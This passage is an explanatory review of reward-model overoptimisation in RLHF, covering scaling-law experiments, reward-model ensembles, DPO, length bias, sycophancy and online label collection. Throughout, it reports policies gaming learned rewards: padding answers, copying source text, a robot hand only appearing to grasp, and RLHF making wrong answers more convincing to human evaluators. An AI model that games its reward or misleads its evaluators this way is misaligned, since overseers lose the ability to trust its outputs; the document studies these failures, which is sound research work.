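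The experiment increased the number of comparisons and the number of prompts together, so it can't separate their effects. Every prompt contributed 300 comparisons, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest covered 1,000. Collecting 300,000 comparisons on two prompts might have helped very little. Aouad and colleagues also used the gold model to find the best number of draws for each proxy. A developer without a gold model would have to guess that number, and would usually end up below the peak.

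### Holding the policy back

The KL penalty is the usual safeguard against overshooting, but Gao and colleagues found little benefit from it. They ran most of their RL experiments without one. When they varied the penalty, the gold reward depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point. A stronger penalty made the policy settle at a shorter distance, but stopping an unpenalised run early would have had the same result. At any given distance, the penalised policies had higher proxy rewards but no higher gold rewards, so the penalty widened the gap between the two.

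Gao and colleagues warn that this result could be particularly sensitive to the settings of the training algorithm. The algorithm they used, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), limits how far each update can move the policy from its recent version, so even the runs with no explicit penalty were somewhat constrained. They could not explain why this indirect limit seemed to cause less overoptimisation than an explicit penalty.

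Fresh labels are another option. Gao and colleagues extend their RL formula to repeated rounds of labelling and training and, under simplifying assumptions, predict that these rounds raise the final gold reward.

### Several reward models instead of one

An ensemble of separately trained reward models gives a rough version of the uncertainty estimate that pessimism needs, because the models' scores should disagree more where the data don't determine the right score.

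Coste and colleagues trained ensembles of five reward models on identical data, varying only the random starting weights of the layer that outputs the score and the order of the training examples. They compared three ways of combining the five scores: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a penalty proportional to the variance.

Suppose the five members score a padded answer at 3.0, 0.7, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.4, and a plain one at 1.0, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8. The padded answer has the higher mean, 1.0 against 0.9, because one member mistakenly gives it 3.0. The plain answer wins by 0.8 to 0.4 if we use the minimum score instead, and by 0.90 to 0.49 if we subtract 0.5 times the variance from the mean.

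The policy in these experiments was a 1.4-billion-parameter open model from the Pythia family, and the gold standard was a 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on human preferences. In many runs, Coste and colleagues also reversed 25% of the labels at random to imitate how often human labellers disagree. They reproduced the main findings of Gao and colleagues in this setting, but without the reversed labels they had difficulty seeing any overoptimisation in best-of-n, even with up to 12,500 draws.

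With noisy labels and best-of-n, the ensembles raised the final gold reward by about 75% over a single reward model of 44 million parameters. Taking the minimum of an ensemble's scores or penalising their variance prevented overoptimisation entirely, while taking the mean did not. The 75% gain overstates how different the answers were, because in a prompt-by-prompt comparison of gold scores, the ensembles' choices beat the single model's only about 58% of the time. With proxy reward models of 1.3 billion parameters, the ensembles won more than 70% of the time.

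In RL, the ensembles reduced overoptimisation but did not eliminate it on their own. When Coste and colleagues took the minimum of the members' scores or penalised their variance, adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 was enough to eliminate it. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which lowered gold reward considerably. Combining the ensemble with the small KL penalty still worked when they extended training from 3,000 steps to 10,000. Most of the benefit came from the first four members, so the extra compute is manageable, at least for reward models this small.

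An ensemble helps only where its members disagree. If a dataset contains hardly any pairs that separate length from completeness, all five members may learn to reward length, and taking the lowest of their scores does not correct the error. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023) found in *Helping or Herding?* that optimising against a whole ensemble still produced several recognisable hacks, because every member made similar errors on them.

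Ensemble members do differ to some extent. *Helping or Herding?* also reports that reward models that perform alike on familiar data can give very different rewards on other data, and a policy tuned against one of them may show no improvement according to another trained on the same comparisons. The labels evidently leave much of the reward undetermined, and each network generalises differently. Eisenstein and colleagues got more useful disagreement from reward models pretrained from different random seeds than from models that differed only in fine-tuning, the kind Coste and colleagues used. The best ensembles therefore take a lot of compute, since each member needs its own pretraining run.

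Later work has mostly tried to reduce the compute that ensembles need. According to the survey of earlier methods in *UMM-RM* (2025), some researchers attach several scoring layers to one shared network, and others average the weights of several reward models into one. A third group gives each member a small set of extra weights, which the survey says worked better against reward hacking. Sharing a network saves compute but gives the members more in common, which Eisenstein and colleagues' evidence suggests makes an ensemble worse at catching shared errors.

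### Overoptimisation without a reward model

Many developers now skip the separate reward model and use direct preference optimisation (DPO) or one of its relatives. DPO takes the formula for the ideal policy under a KL penalty of weight β, with its factor of exp(reward/β), and solves it for the reward:

implied reward = β × log(policy's probability / starting model's probability) + a constant for the prompt

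The constant cancels when we subtract the implied rewards of two answers to the same prompt, so a developer can put the implied rewards straight into the Bradley-Terry loss and train the policy on the comparisons. Suppose β is 0.1, and the policy has made the preferred answer 20 times as likely as before and the rejected answer half as likely. The gap in implied reward is then 0.1 × log 40, or 0.37, which corresponds to a 59% chance that a person would choose the preferred answer. Since the labeller did choose it, training keeps widening the gap.

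Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that overoptimisation occurs even without a separate proxy to exploit. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two variants, IPO and SLiC, which apply different loss functions to the same implied rewards. Instead of a gold reward, they used how often GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to the one in the dataset.

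As the KL constraint loosened, this win rate rose and then fell for all three methods. Under loose constraints, the 6.9-billion-parameter models often did best after a quarter of one pass through the data and then got worse. The 1-billion-parameter model started to overoptimise almost immediately. The largest model trained with IPO showed little or no decline.

The RL formula of Gao and colleagues fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in d, the shape of their best-of-n formula, fitted about equally well. The results are therefore better evidence that win rates rise and then fall than for any particular equation. Length explained part of the decline, and the weaker models relied on it most. Adding a correction for length to the objective did not stop overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

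Rafailov and colleagues trace the problem to limited data. For example, suppose a prompt has only three possible answers, A, B and C. One labeller prefers A to B, another prefers B to A, and nobody compares either with C. If the starting model writes A and B equally often, any policy that also does so minimises the DPO loss. This includes a policy that writes A and B half the time each, and one that writes each of them 1% of the time and C the other 98%. The comparisons give no reason to prefer either policy, even though C might be a very bad answer.

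A real dataset covers a minute fraction of all possible answers, so probability can shift to many answers that nobody has labelled. In a small simulation built to resemble text generation, all three methods moved substantial probability onto sequences that were missing from the data. In ordinary RLHF, a reward model's error on C does no harm until the policy generates C and receives too high a score for it, whereas DPO can shift the policy towards C even if no person or model has scored it.

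### Accuracy is a poor guide

Developers usually judge a reward model by its performance on held-out comparisons. Gao and colleagues suspected that two reward models with the same held-out loss would be equally robust to optimisation, whatever their size and amount of training data. Their results weakly supported this.

Later results mostly go against it. Among five of Coste and colleagues' reward models, the one with the highest held-out loss did not overoptimise while others with lower losses did, although the losses differed only slightly. Rafailov and colleagues compared the accuracy of each policy's implied reward with the quality of its summaries and found no discernible relationship within any one model size.

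*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) provides the most detailed test. A generative reward model is a language model that reads two answers and writes a verdict. The gold model was a Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters, trained to predict which of two Reddit stories had received more votes. It labelled pairs of stories for two kinds of smaller judge, one that gave its verdict at once and one that wrote out its reasoning first. Each judge then compared new pairs of stories that a policy wrote during training, and the policy learned from the verdicts by DPO.

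The reasoning judges agreed with the gold model more often than the immediate judges did at every size, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Yet in seven of eight matched settings, the policy trained with the immediate judge reached a higher peak rating from the gold model. The average lead was 126 Elo points, which implies winning about two matches in three.

Training the reasoning judge for longer didn't reliably help either. A judge with 79.2% accuracy produced a better policy than a later version of the same judge with 82.3%. In another comparison, a policy trained with a specially trained 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge rose to 803 points and then fell to 501. A policy trained with the same judge before its special training scored 542, even though that judge was right only 60% of the time on the gold model's comparisons, against about 83% for the trained one.

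Raychev and colleagues are cautious about ranking the two kinds of judge. The judges differed in training method as well as format, so the reasoning itself may not have caused the worse result. The gold model also gave immediate verdicts and came from the same family, which could have biased the comparison. A different and much larger Qwen3 model compared the best stories from each side and preferred those from the immediate judges in 42 of 80 cases, which is close to chance.

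The evidence that a larger judge helps seems firmer. With a 4-billion-parameter policy, replacing a 4-billion-parameter immediate judge with a 14-billion-parameter one raised the best gold rating from 1,488 to 1,719. This agrees with Gao and colleagues' finding that larger proxies are harder to exploit.

The effect of policy size is less settled. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their best gold reward at almost the same KL divergence. Under Raychev and colleagues' reasoning judge, an 8-billion-parameter policy peaked at about step 130 and a 4-billion-parameter policy at about step 320. Training steps and KL divergence measure different things, so the results don't strictly conflict, but the later one gives some reason to think that stronger policies may exploit a reward model sooner.

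### What a gold model cannot detect

All these experiments use the gold model's score as the measure of a good answer. In the riddle, the gold model gave the pothole 0.55 and the sponge 0.48, so the search ended on a higher-scoring answer than it had found at ten draws, but most people would disagree that it was better. Coste and colleagues asked their policies for the airport closest to Seattle. The policy trained on a single reward model kept repeating that the airport was a major hub. A policy trained on an ensemble, whose answers Coste and colleagues count among their strong results, avoided the repetition but placed Seattle-Tacoma airport about 70 miles east of the city, when it is a short drive to the south.

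Any judge that reads one pair at a time will miss some faults. In one of Raychev and colleagues' highly rated runs, 94% of the stories began with the same line, which someone reading a few dozen in a row would notice immediately.

Coste and colleagues simulated noise by reversing labels at random, so their experiments do not reproduce the mistakes that most labellers share, which are not random.

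Gao and colleagues say the main limitation of their work is that their curves measure only the overoptimisation that comes from the difference between the proxy and the labels, not the part that comes from the difference between the labels and what people actually want. Their example is a simulated robot hand from early research on human feedback. People judged whether the hand had grasped a ball, and it learned to place itself so that it only appeared to. A gold model trained on those judgements would have scored this behaviour highly, and the gold curve would have kept rising.

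## Experiments with human raters: when the labels themselves are wrong

Some researchers have paid people, instead of using a gold model, to judge what an optimised policy writes. Human judgements then both train the reward model and test the policy. Raters will notice bad answers if the policy has exploited a flaw that only the reward model has. But if the policy has exploited a mistake that the raters also make, they will approve of the result, and only an independent check, such as a known right answer, can expose it.

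### Raters who noticed the problem

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) measured such a curve with human raters two years before Gao and colleagues published theirs. The team, at OpenAI, trained models to summarise Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens (words or pieces of words). They then optimised a range of policies against an early reward model, varying the strength of the KL penalty, and asked labellers to compare the policies' summaries with those the posters had written.

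Light optimisation against the reward model improved the summaries, but further optimisation made them worse, contrary to the model's predictions. Under the strongest optimisation, the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with the labellers' preferences. One policy, with a KL divergence of about 250 nats from its starting model, produced long, poor summaries full of quirks, though they still gave the rough gist of the posts.

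The reward model's training data largely explain this. Only about 2,600 of its roughly 47,000 comparisons included a summary from a policy trained by reinforcement learning. That policy was 1.8 nats from its starting model, and the most strongly optimised best-of-n summaries in the data were at 3.2 nats. The comparisons therefore included almost nothing like the summaries at 250 nats. Labellers could tell that those summaries were bad, so comparisons that included them would have given the reward model the information it lacked.

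The same experiments provide evidence from human judges for a later finding by Gao and colleagues. At equal average reward, labellers found summaries from best-of-n and reinforcement learning about equally good, even though reinforcement learning had moved the policy further from its starting point.

### Two reward models from the same raters

Collecting human verdicts throughout training is slow and expensive, so Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, also tried a cheaper test. They had about 140,000 comparisons from crowdworkers who chatted with Anthropic's models, picking the more helpful of two replies in one task and the more harmful in another. The researchers split the comparisons in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They then trained a policy against the first model and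 used the second only to score the policy's answers.

With 52-billion-parameter reward models, the two scores stayed close for about the first 150,000 training samples. After that, the first model's score rose above the second's, which suggests that the policy had found answers that scored highly because of quirks in one half of the data. More comparisons would make such quirks rarer. Larger reward models were also more robust than smaller ones.

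However, both halves came from the same pool of crowdworkers, so the two reward models may share errors, as members of an ensemble can. Bai and colleagues call the experiments inconclusive for this reason. The test shows that overoptimisation had begun by about 150,000 samples, but it could have begun earlier.

They also asked crowdworkers to compare versions of their final policy from different stages of training. The workers' ratings rose during training, but by much less than the reward model had predicted. Errors in the reward model explain only part of this gap, because a significant share came from a change in the conversations. During training, the reward model scored single replies at the end of conversations that other models had written, while in the crowdworkers' test the policies wrote the replies at every turn.

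An earlier failure in the same project came from the question workers answered. Some policies responded to any sign of displeasure by recommending therapy or professional help. In the harmfulness task, workers had always chosen the worse reply, so the reward model learned what to avoid but little about what a thoughtful reply to a difficult message looks like. Another 40,000 comparisons of the same kind would not have fixed this. Bai and colleagues reduced the problem by training on more helpfulness prompts, and planned to ask workers for the best reply in future.

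### How much of the length bias comes from people

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much reward models depend on length. They trained Llama models with 7 billion parameters on three datasets. The first, WebGPT, contained 19,600 examples with human preference labels for long answers to open-ended questions. The second contained answers to technical questions, ranked by upvotes, and the third contained synthetic pairs generated by prompting for better or worse replies.

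Reinforcement learning made the answers longer on all three datasets, with the average length on WebGPT rising from 100 to 230 tokens. To separate the effect of length from other improvements, Singhal and colleagues sorted answers into 20-token bands and compared the starting and trained models within each band. On WebGPT, the average reward rose by 0.82 overall but by only 0.02 within bands, so 98% of the gain came from the shift to longer answers. The share was 73% for the synthetic pairs and 47% for the technical questions. The 98% figure is uncertain because the two models' WebGPT answers barely overlapped in length. With a stronger KL penalty, the share for WebGPT was 85%.

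Singhal and colleagues also trained a policy with length as its only reward. On WebGPT, its answers beat the starting model's 56% of the time, compared with 58% for a policy trained on the learned reward. The judges were AI models that imitate human annotators, and they may themselves be biased towards long answers. Length alone doesn't explain the result, though, because picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model gave longer answers than the policy trained on length (an average of 141 tokens against 118) but a win rate of only 48%. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty stopped the policy from padding its answers with repetition, so it learned to be more descriptive.

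Human judges rated RLHF more favourably in the summarising project. After a correction for length, labellers still preferred the 6.7-billion-parameter policy's summaries to those people had written of their own posts about 65% of the time, only about five points lower than before the correction. The tight limit on length probably helped.

People seem to favour longer answers a little, and reward models exaggerate the preference. In all three of Singhal and colleagues' datasets, raters preferred the longer answer only slightly more often than the shorter one, yet on WebGPT the reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.72 with length. One form of data augmentation cut the correlation to 0.35, while accuracy on held-out comparisons rose from 61.5% to 62.5%. The reward model had evidently relied on length much more than was necessary to predict the raters' choices.

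An experiment by Stiennon and colleagues separates the two biases more directly. They asked labellers to improve summaries with small edits, then had other people compare the versions without knowing which had been edited. When the edit made the summary longer, both the people and the larger reward model preferred it about 89% of the time. When the edit made it shorter, people preferred it 76% of the time and the reward model only about 65%. The 13-point drop among people may reflect a preference for length, or the longer edits may have been better. Either way, the reward model's drop was nearly twice as large.

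More recent work treats length as one of several shortcuts that a reward model can learn from biased data. Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, change the training loss in two ways. Their method requires a larger score gap between answers that are alike in length, tone and similar features, since something else must explain the rater's choice between them. It also adds a penalty proportional to the squared correlation between the score and each such feature, so reducing a correlation from 0.72 to 0.35 would cut that penalty by about three quarters. They report that the method consistently improved accuracy on comparisons unlike the training data.

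This approach requires developers to name the shortcuts in advance, and it assumes that a good reward should not depend on them. That assumption is roughly true for length but worse for agreement with the user, because users are often right.

### Agreement and unchecked claims

Raters themselves seem to contribute more to sycophancy, the habit of matching a user's beliefs at the expense of the truth. It became widely known in 2025, when OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update because of it, but researchers had already looked for its source in human comparisons. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found it in all five AI assistants they tested, across four kinds of writing task. In existing preference data, raters were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's views. Both people and reward models sometimes rated a convincing sycophantic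 answer above a correct one, and optimising against the reward models sometimes made answers less truthful.

Such errors easily got into the labels in Bai and colleagues' project. They told crowdworkers that "lying isn't helpful" and asked them to reward only replies that were both helpful and honest. They did not expect the workers to do much fact-checking, and the workers often preferred replies containing web links that didn't work, which they could have discovered with one click. On about 320 comparisons, Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers about 63% of the time. The researchers agreed slightly more often with the largest reward model, perhaps because a model trained on many workers' choices averages out some of their individual mistakes.

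In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) cast some doubt on the idea that preference labels are to blame for sycophancy. They tested 13 open models from five families at every available stage of training. Dropping a stated answer when the user objects was largely absent from the base models but present in every model with any later training. When the objection named an alternative answer, most of these models gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones.

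The later training began with imitation of written answers, before any preference optimisation. If models already give in at that stage, preference comparisons cannot be the only cause. Human preferences could still have contributed indirectly, for example if an assistant trained with RLHF wrote some of the answers. Yao and colleagues also conclude that sycophancy covers two behaviours with different origins, so one explanation is unlikely to fit both.

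Another weakness is that comparisons don't record why a rater chose an answer. Fact-checking tools might change the choice of a rater who doesn't know that the agreeable answer is false, but not that of a rater who knows and still prefers to be agreed with. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) reviews the research and identifies five core ways of measuring sycophancy, but finds no evaluation of how people perceive it.

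### Convincing answers and correct answers

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) studies how raters are fooled, using question answering and programming tasks where the researchers could check answers independently of human judgment. RLHF made wrong answers more convincing to evaluators with limited time.

To test whether an imperfect reward was responsible, the researchers repeated the training with a perfect one. The policy earned a reward only if its answer to a question was correct, or if its program passed every unit test. Correctness increased, but human approval rose only slightly or fell. The policy's explanations for its answers to questions were generally unconvincing, so evaluators tended to mark those answers "unsure". The researchers conclude that the policy learned to exploit human weaknesses from the imperfect reward, and that the perfect reward had fewer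 side effects.

That conclusion is plausible, but the comparison changed two things at once. The perfect reward was accurate and also ignored explanations, so it did not reward the policy for being more persuasive about either true or false claims. Rewarding correct answers with clear explanations would have better tested whether accuracy alone removes the problem.

The result shows that training can make approval and correctness diverge, which limits what the other experiments with people can establish. Labellers came to dislike Stiennon and colleagues' most optimised summaries, so something was clearly wrong with those summaries. But the rise in crowdworkers' ratings of Anthropic's policy shows only that its replies became more appealing, and they may not have become more accurate.

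### What more labels can repair

Suppose raters compare pairs in which one answer is correct and the other is wrong but agreeable, and they choose the correct answer 55% of the time. Correct answers then have a 68% chance of winning the majority of 21 comparisons and about a 99.9% chance of winning the majority of 1,001. A reward model trained on the small sample could easily learn the wrong ranking, and more labels of the same kind would correct it.

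If raters choose the correct answer only 45% of the time, these figures reverse. The correct answer wins the majority of 21 comparisons 32% of the time, and the majority of 1,001 less than 0.1% of the time. A reward model trained on a small dataset may be right by luck, but a large dataset almost eliminates that chance. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the model learns to score the wrong answer 0.2 points higher. It then predicts the raters' choices as well as any model could, so held-out comparisons from the same raters don't reveal the error. Taking the majority vote of three raters on every pair makes the labels worse, because the majority chooses the wrong answer 57% of the time instead of 55%.

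Wang and colleagues classify both needless length and sycophancy as surface features that a policy amplifies because they correlate with high scores. That describes the policy's behaviour well, but the fix depends on whether the error comes from the reward model or the raters. Most of the length problem seems to come from the reward model, so more comparisons between short, complete answers and long, padded ones should reduce it. When raters themselves prefer an agreeable falsehood, collecting more comparisons doesn't help because the new labels repeat the same error.

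It can be hard to tell whether a reward model fails because its labels are wrong or because its training data has a gap. Bai and colleagues gave their reward models a question about American presidential elections with two human-written replies. In one, the writer admitted not knowing the answer. The other was a fluent account of the Electoral College which said that there are 270 electors and that a candidate needs at least 250 of them. (There are 538, and a candidate needs 270.) The reward models scored the fluent reply much higher. Bai and colleagues suggest that the models failed because they had trained only on text from models, which would be a gap in the data. But crowdworkers who don't click on links might not check the number of electors either, and in that case a thousand similar comparisons would not have helped. Showing the pair to a few dozen crowdworkers would have been a cheap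 way to test this.

### Raters with more help

Developers can also try to reduce raters' errors by giving them more time, better tools or AI-written critiques of the answers. If this help raises the share of correct choices from 45% to 55%, extra labels improve the reward model instead of making it worse. Twenty-one comparisons from raters with this help would be more useful than any number from raters without it.

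Stiennon and colleagues report some measurements, mostly of how often raters agreed. In an earlier summarising project, labellers had approved of summaries that the researchers considered fairly poor. Stiennon and colleagues therefore trained their labellers, gave them regular feedback, and had them write down what each summary seemed to mean before they saw the post. On one set of comparisons, these labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, while the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. The later project also differed from the earlier one in other ways, so the training may not explain all of the improvement.

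In part of the training data, using the majority vote of three labellers instead of a single label raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. If labellers had erred independently and at the same rate on every pair, the majority vote would have reached 81%. The smaller gain suggests the disagreements were concentrated in particular pairs, either because those pairs were close calls or because labellers shared a view that the researchers did not.

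Discussion had a larger effect. Researchers judging alone agreed on about 65% of the hardest comparisons and 80% of the easiest. They agreed on about 95% of the comparisons they had discussed. Some of that increase presumably came from people pointing out errors that others had missed, and some from people deferring to colleagues. Stiennon and colleagues also suggest training AI systems to help people evaluate answers quickly and accurately, but they did not test the idea.

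When raters prefer another summary to the reference, closer checking sometimes shows that they were right. Stiennon and colleagues were surprised that raters preferred the first three sentences of a news article to its reference summary. They examined 143 of these judgements and found 20 in which the raters had strongly favoured the opening sentences. In 13 of the 20, the reference summary left out a key point, and in 10 it included information that wasn't in the article.

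Checking labels carefully means collecting fewer of them. Stiennon and colleagues usually collected one label per comparison so that they could cover more pairs, and they found that discarding low-confidence labels or those from less reliable workers did not improve the reward model's accuracy. This is good evidence that noisy labels are worth keeping, but it is little evidence about errors the workers share, because they measured accuracy against other labels from the same workforce.

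## Collecting fresher and better-chosen comparisons

Developers can get more from each label with the same raters by changing which answers the raters compare and when. In offline feedback, people compare answers once, before policy training starts, and the reward model then stays fixed. Online feedback has people compare the policy's own answers while it trains, and the developer keeps updating the reward model.

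Online feedback would probably have caught the padded kettle answer early. As the policy's answers grow from 250 words to 350, labellers start to see both lengths. The extra hundred words add nothing, so labellers stop favouring the longer answer, and the updated reward model stops rewarding length in that range. Training then no longer pushes the policy towards 600 words. This works only if labellers dislike the padding.

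### Labels gathered during training

The Atari experiments in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), which preceded RLHF for language models, included a test of when to collect comparisons. Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained programs on games and simulated robots. As each program played, contractors or an automatic stand-in compared one- to two-second clips of its play, and the reward model trained on every comparison collected so far.

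Christiano and colleagues also tried gathering all the comparisons at the start. On Pong, this sometimes produced a program that learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, so rallies went on indefinitely. A beginner presumably loses many points and wins few, so early clips show what to avoid but little about how to score. Because Pong has its own score to check against, the program was clearly exploiting a flaw in the learned reward. They report that online feedback, collected during training, prevented this kind of exploitation.

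Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, repeated the comparison using human labels and a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. Labellers picked the best of four texts. In the online runs, the team retrained the reward model 19 times during policy training and collected three quarters of the additional labels by the halfway point.

For summaries of Reddit posts, labellers preferred the online policy to the offline one 71% of the time, and the offline policy's summaries were often inaccurate. The timing of label collection made no real difference on two simpler tasks, which were to continue a passage from a book for 24 tokens, either cheerfully or with vivid physical description. With 5,000 labels each, the online policy won 50% of comparisons against the offline policy on the cheerful task and 52% on the descriptive one. Using 20,000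 labels offline made little difference either, as that policy won 52% and 53% of comparisons against the offline policy with 5,000. The reward model had apparently learned most of what it needed from the first 5,000 labels, so fresher or additional labels could add little.

The 71% measures labellers' approval, and there is reason to think the policy earned some of it without summarising well. The trained summarisers mostly copied whole sentences from the source. Labellers preferred the results to summaries written by people, but not to the first three sentences of the source. Their instructions penalised inaccuracy but did not mention copying, and some labellers seem to have checked for copied text as a quick test of accuracy. A policy that copies will always pass that test, so another 19 rounds with the same labellers would only reinforce the copying. Ziegler and colleagues call it "perilous"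 to evaluate a model with the same workforce that trained it.

Bai and colleagues also collected fresh comparisons and retrained at intervals when they built Anthropic's assistant. Later researchers cite that project as evidence that regular retraining improves performance and limits overoptimisation.

*LIONs* (2024) gives a rough idea of how many labels fresh comparisons can save. A model trained by DPO on 10,000 offline comparisons and then on 10,000 online ones did about as well on a chat benchmark as a model trained on 100,000 offline comparisons. Online training did little to improve scores on benchmarks of knowledge and core skills. An AI model judges the chat benchmark, so a hack that exploited a flaw in that judge would also have raised the score.

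### What repeated rounds should add

Gao and colleagues used their RL formula to predict the value of fresh labels. For a single round of training over a distance d, the formula gives a gold reward of d(α − β log d). Suppose a developer splits the same distance into k equal rounds and trains a new reward model on new labels before each one. A single round then covers a distance of d/k and gains

(d/k) × (α − β log(d/k))

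The k rounds together gain k times as much. Because log(d/k) is log d − log k, the total comes to

gold reward = d(α − β log d) + βd log k

The first part is the gold reward one round would have achieved, and βd log k is what retraining adds. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, the gold reward from a single round peaks at 1.36, at a distance of 2.72. Over the same distance, two rounds give a gold reward of 2.30 and four give 3.24, so each doubling of the number of rounds adds 0.94.

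Splitting the distance d into k rounds doesn't change the α term, because it is linear in d. Each round contributes αd/k, so the total is still αd. Gao and colleagues connect α to regressional Goodhart, and a new reward model trained on equally noisy labels loses the same share of each gain to noise. They connect β mainly to extremal Goodhart, which new labels on the policy's latest answers can reduce.

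The derivation assumes that α and β are the same in every round. This is optimistic in one respect, because it gives a policy as much to gain in the fourth round as in the first, whereas in Gao and colleagues' experiments a 6-billion-parameter policy started out better than a 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less. The same assumption is pessimistic in another respect, because a developer who pools the labels from all the rounds should get a better reward model each time. The derivation also assumes that distances add up across rounds, which is plausible because d grew roughly in proportion to the number of training steps in single runs without a KL penalty.

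The prediction cannot hold for a large number of rounds, because if d stays fixed, the predicted gold reward grows without limit as k rises. Every round also starts near d = 0, where the formula's infinite slope makes it unreliable. Gao and colleagues expect the formula to fail when rounds become too short, but they did not test how short that is. The prediction is a good argument that retraining reduces overoptimisation, but a poor guide to how many rounds to run.

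### Choosing which answers to compare

In March 2026, Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported much larger savings from combining fresh labels with a careful choice of questions. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, they started from a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters and used 200,000 training prompts, ranging from creative writing to mathematics. They compared four ways of collecting one label per prompt, in batches of 64.

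| Method | Answers that the rater compares | When the reward model and policy change |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | Two from the starting model | After all the labels are in |
| Periodic | Two from the latest policy | Every 400 batches, starting again with all labels so far |
| Online | A random two of 16 from the current policy | After every batch |
| Information-directed | The two of those 16 that the reward model is least sure how to rank | After every batch |

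The information-directed method needs a measure of uncertainty, so Asghari and colleagues added 100 small networks, or heads, to the reward model. Each head computes its own score from the same internal representation of the answer, by adding a fixed random function to a part that learns. With enough labels, the learned parts cancel out the random differences, so the heads agree where labels are plentiful and still differ where they are few. The heads increase the size of the reward model by well under 5%.

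For each prompt, every head predicts the chance that one answer beats the other in each of the 120 possible pairs of the 16 answers. The rater gets the pair whose predictions have the highest variance across heads. If four heads all predict 0.5 for a pair, the variance is zero. The heads agree that the choice is close, so a label would teach the reward model little. If they instead predict 0.9, 0.1, 0.8 and 0.2, the average is still 0.5 but the variance is 0.125, and a label would show which heads are wrong.

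One prompt asked whether a remark about the water in vegetables expressed a positive or negative sentiment. The lowest-variance pair of responses was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", so we would learn almost nothing from a rater's choice between them. The highest-variance pair was "positive" and "Neutral."

As with any ensemble, an error that all 100 heads share produces no disagreement, so the rater is unlikely to see it. In earlier work, Christiano and colleagues similarly selected clips by the variance among several reward models' predictions, and found that this made performance worse on some tasks. They called the method a crude approximation and suggested estimating the value of each label directly.

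### A nudge against collapse

Continuous online training has often been unstable. Asghari and colleagues found that with earlier online algorithms, the policy improved for a number of batches and then got drastically worse. A developer can go back to a version from before the collapse or slow the learning, but both gave worse results than the solution Asghari and colleagues propose, which they call an affirmative nudge.

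Their algorithm changes an answer's probability in proportion to p − 1/2, where p is the reward model's estimate of the chance that the answer beats the other one in its pair. If p is 0.8 for the better answer, that answer gets a push of +0.3 and the worse one gets −0.3. The nudge adds a small positive constant to both. With a constant of 0.05, for example, the pushes become +0.35 and −0.25, so training encourages the better answer a little more strongly than it discourages the worse one.

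It isn't clear whether the collapse was reward hacking. If it was, the reward model's score should have kept rising while the policy got worse, but Asghari and colleagues report only win rates. Instability in the training algorithm is a plausible alternative, since lowering the probability of one answer can raise the probability of answers that nobody has compared, as in DPO. Hou, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Does RLHF Scale?*, also had unstable training and dealt with it similarly, by shrinking negative rewards but not positive ones.

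### Under 20,000 labels against 200,000

With the nudge and the information-directed choice of pairs, fewer than 20,000 labels gave the same win rate over the starting model as 200,000 labels did with offline training. The information-directed method did best over the whole experiment, but the periodic and online methods also did much better than offline training. Periodic training could not have helped by 20,000 labels, because its first retraining came after 25,600.

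The experiment used a reward model in place of human raters. The model was built on Gemini 1.5 Pro, which is much larger than Gemma, and Google had trained it on real human comparisons. The simulated rater converted its scores into probabilities with the Bradley-Terry formula, then chose at random according to those probabilities. The learning algorithm assumes the same formula, so the simulated rater, unlike real ones, matched the algorithm's assumptions exactly.

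The same simulator then judged the finished policies on 1,000 new prompts. Because the prompts were new, the policy can't have merely memorised good answers, but it could still have learned the simulator's quirks. A method that learns a rater's preferences from a tenth of the labels may learn the rater's quirks just as quickly. Asghari and colleagues show a prompt where the information-directed policy solved a simple problem about walking speeds and the offline policy got it wrong, but they chose it as an extreme example. Judgments from a different judge, or from people, would be better evidence.

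The simulator's win rate corresponds to the gold reward in Gao and colleagues' experiments. The result therefore suggests that fresh labels kept the policy from overoptimising its learned reward model badly enough to lose its gains. The win rate does not show how far the learned reward had risen above the simulator's, which is the usual measure of exploitation.

The paper's most striking figure is a projected 1,000-fold gain, with a million labels matching a billion offline ones. Asghari and colleagues got this by fitting a curve to each method,

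win rate = 1 − 0.5 × (n/a)^(−b)

where n is the number of labels and a and b are fitted constants. A higher b means that the remaining losses shrink faster as labels accumulate. For the gain to grow from 10 at 20,000 labels to 1,000 at a million, b has to be about 2.2 times as high for the new method as for offline training. If the true ratio were 1.5, the gain at a million labels would be only about 70. The offline curve would also have to keep its shape up to 5,000 times as many labels as the 200,000 in the experiment. If it flattened out completely before then, no number of offline labels would match the new method, and the gain would be infinite. A ratio like this depends heavily on how poor the baseline is, so the tenfold saving that the team observed is a more useful figure.

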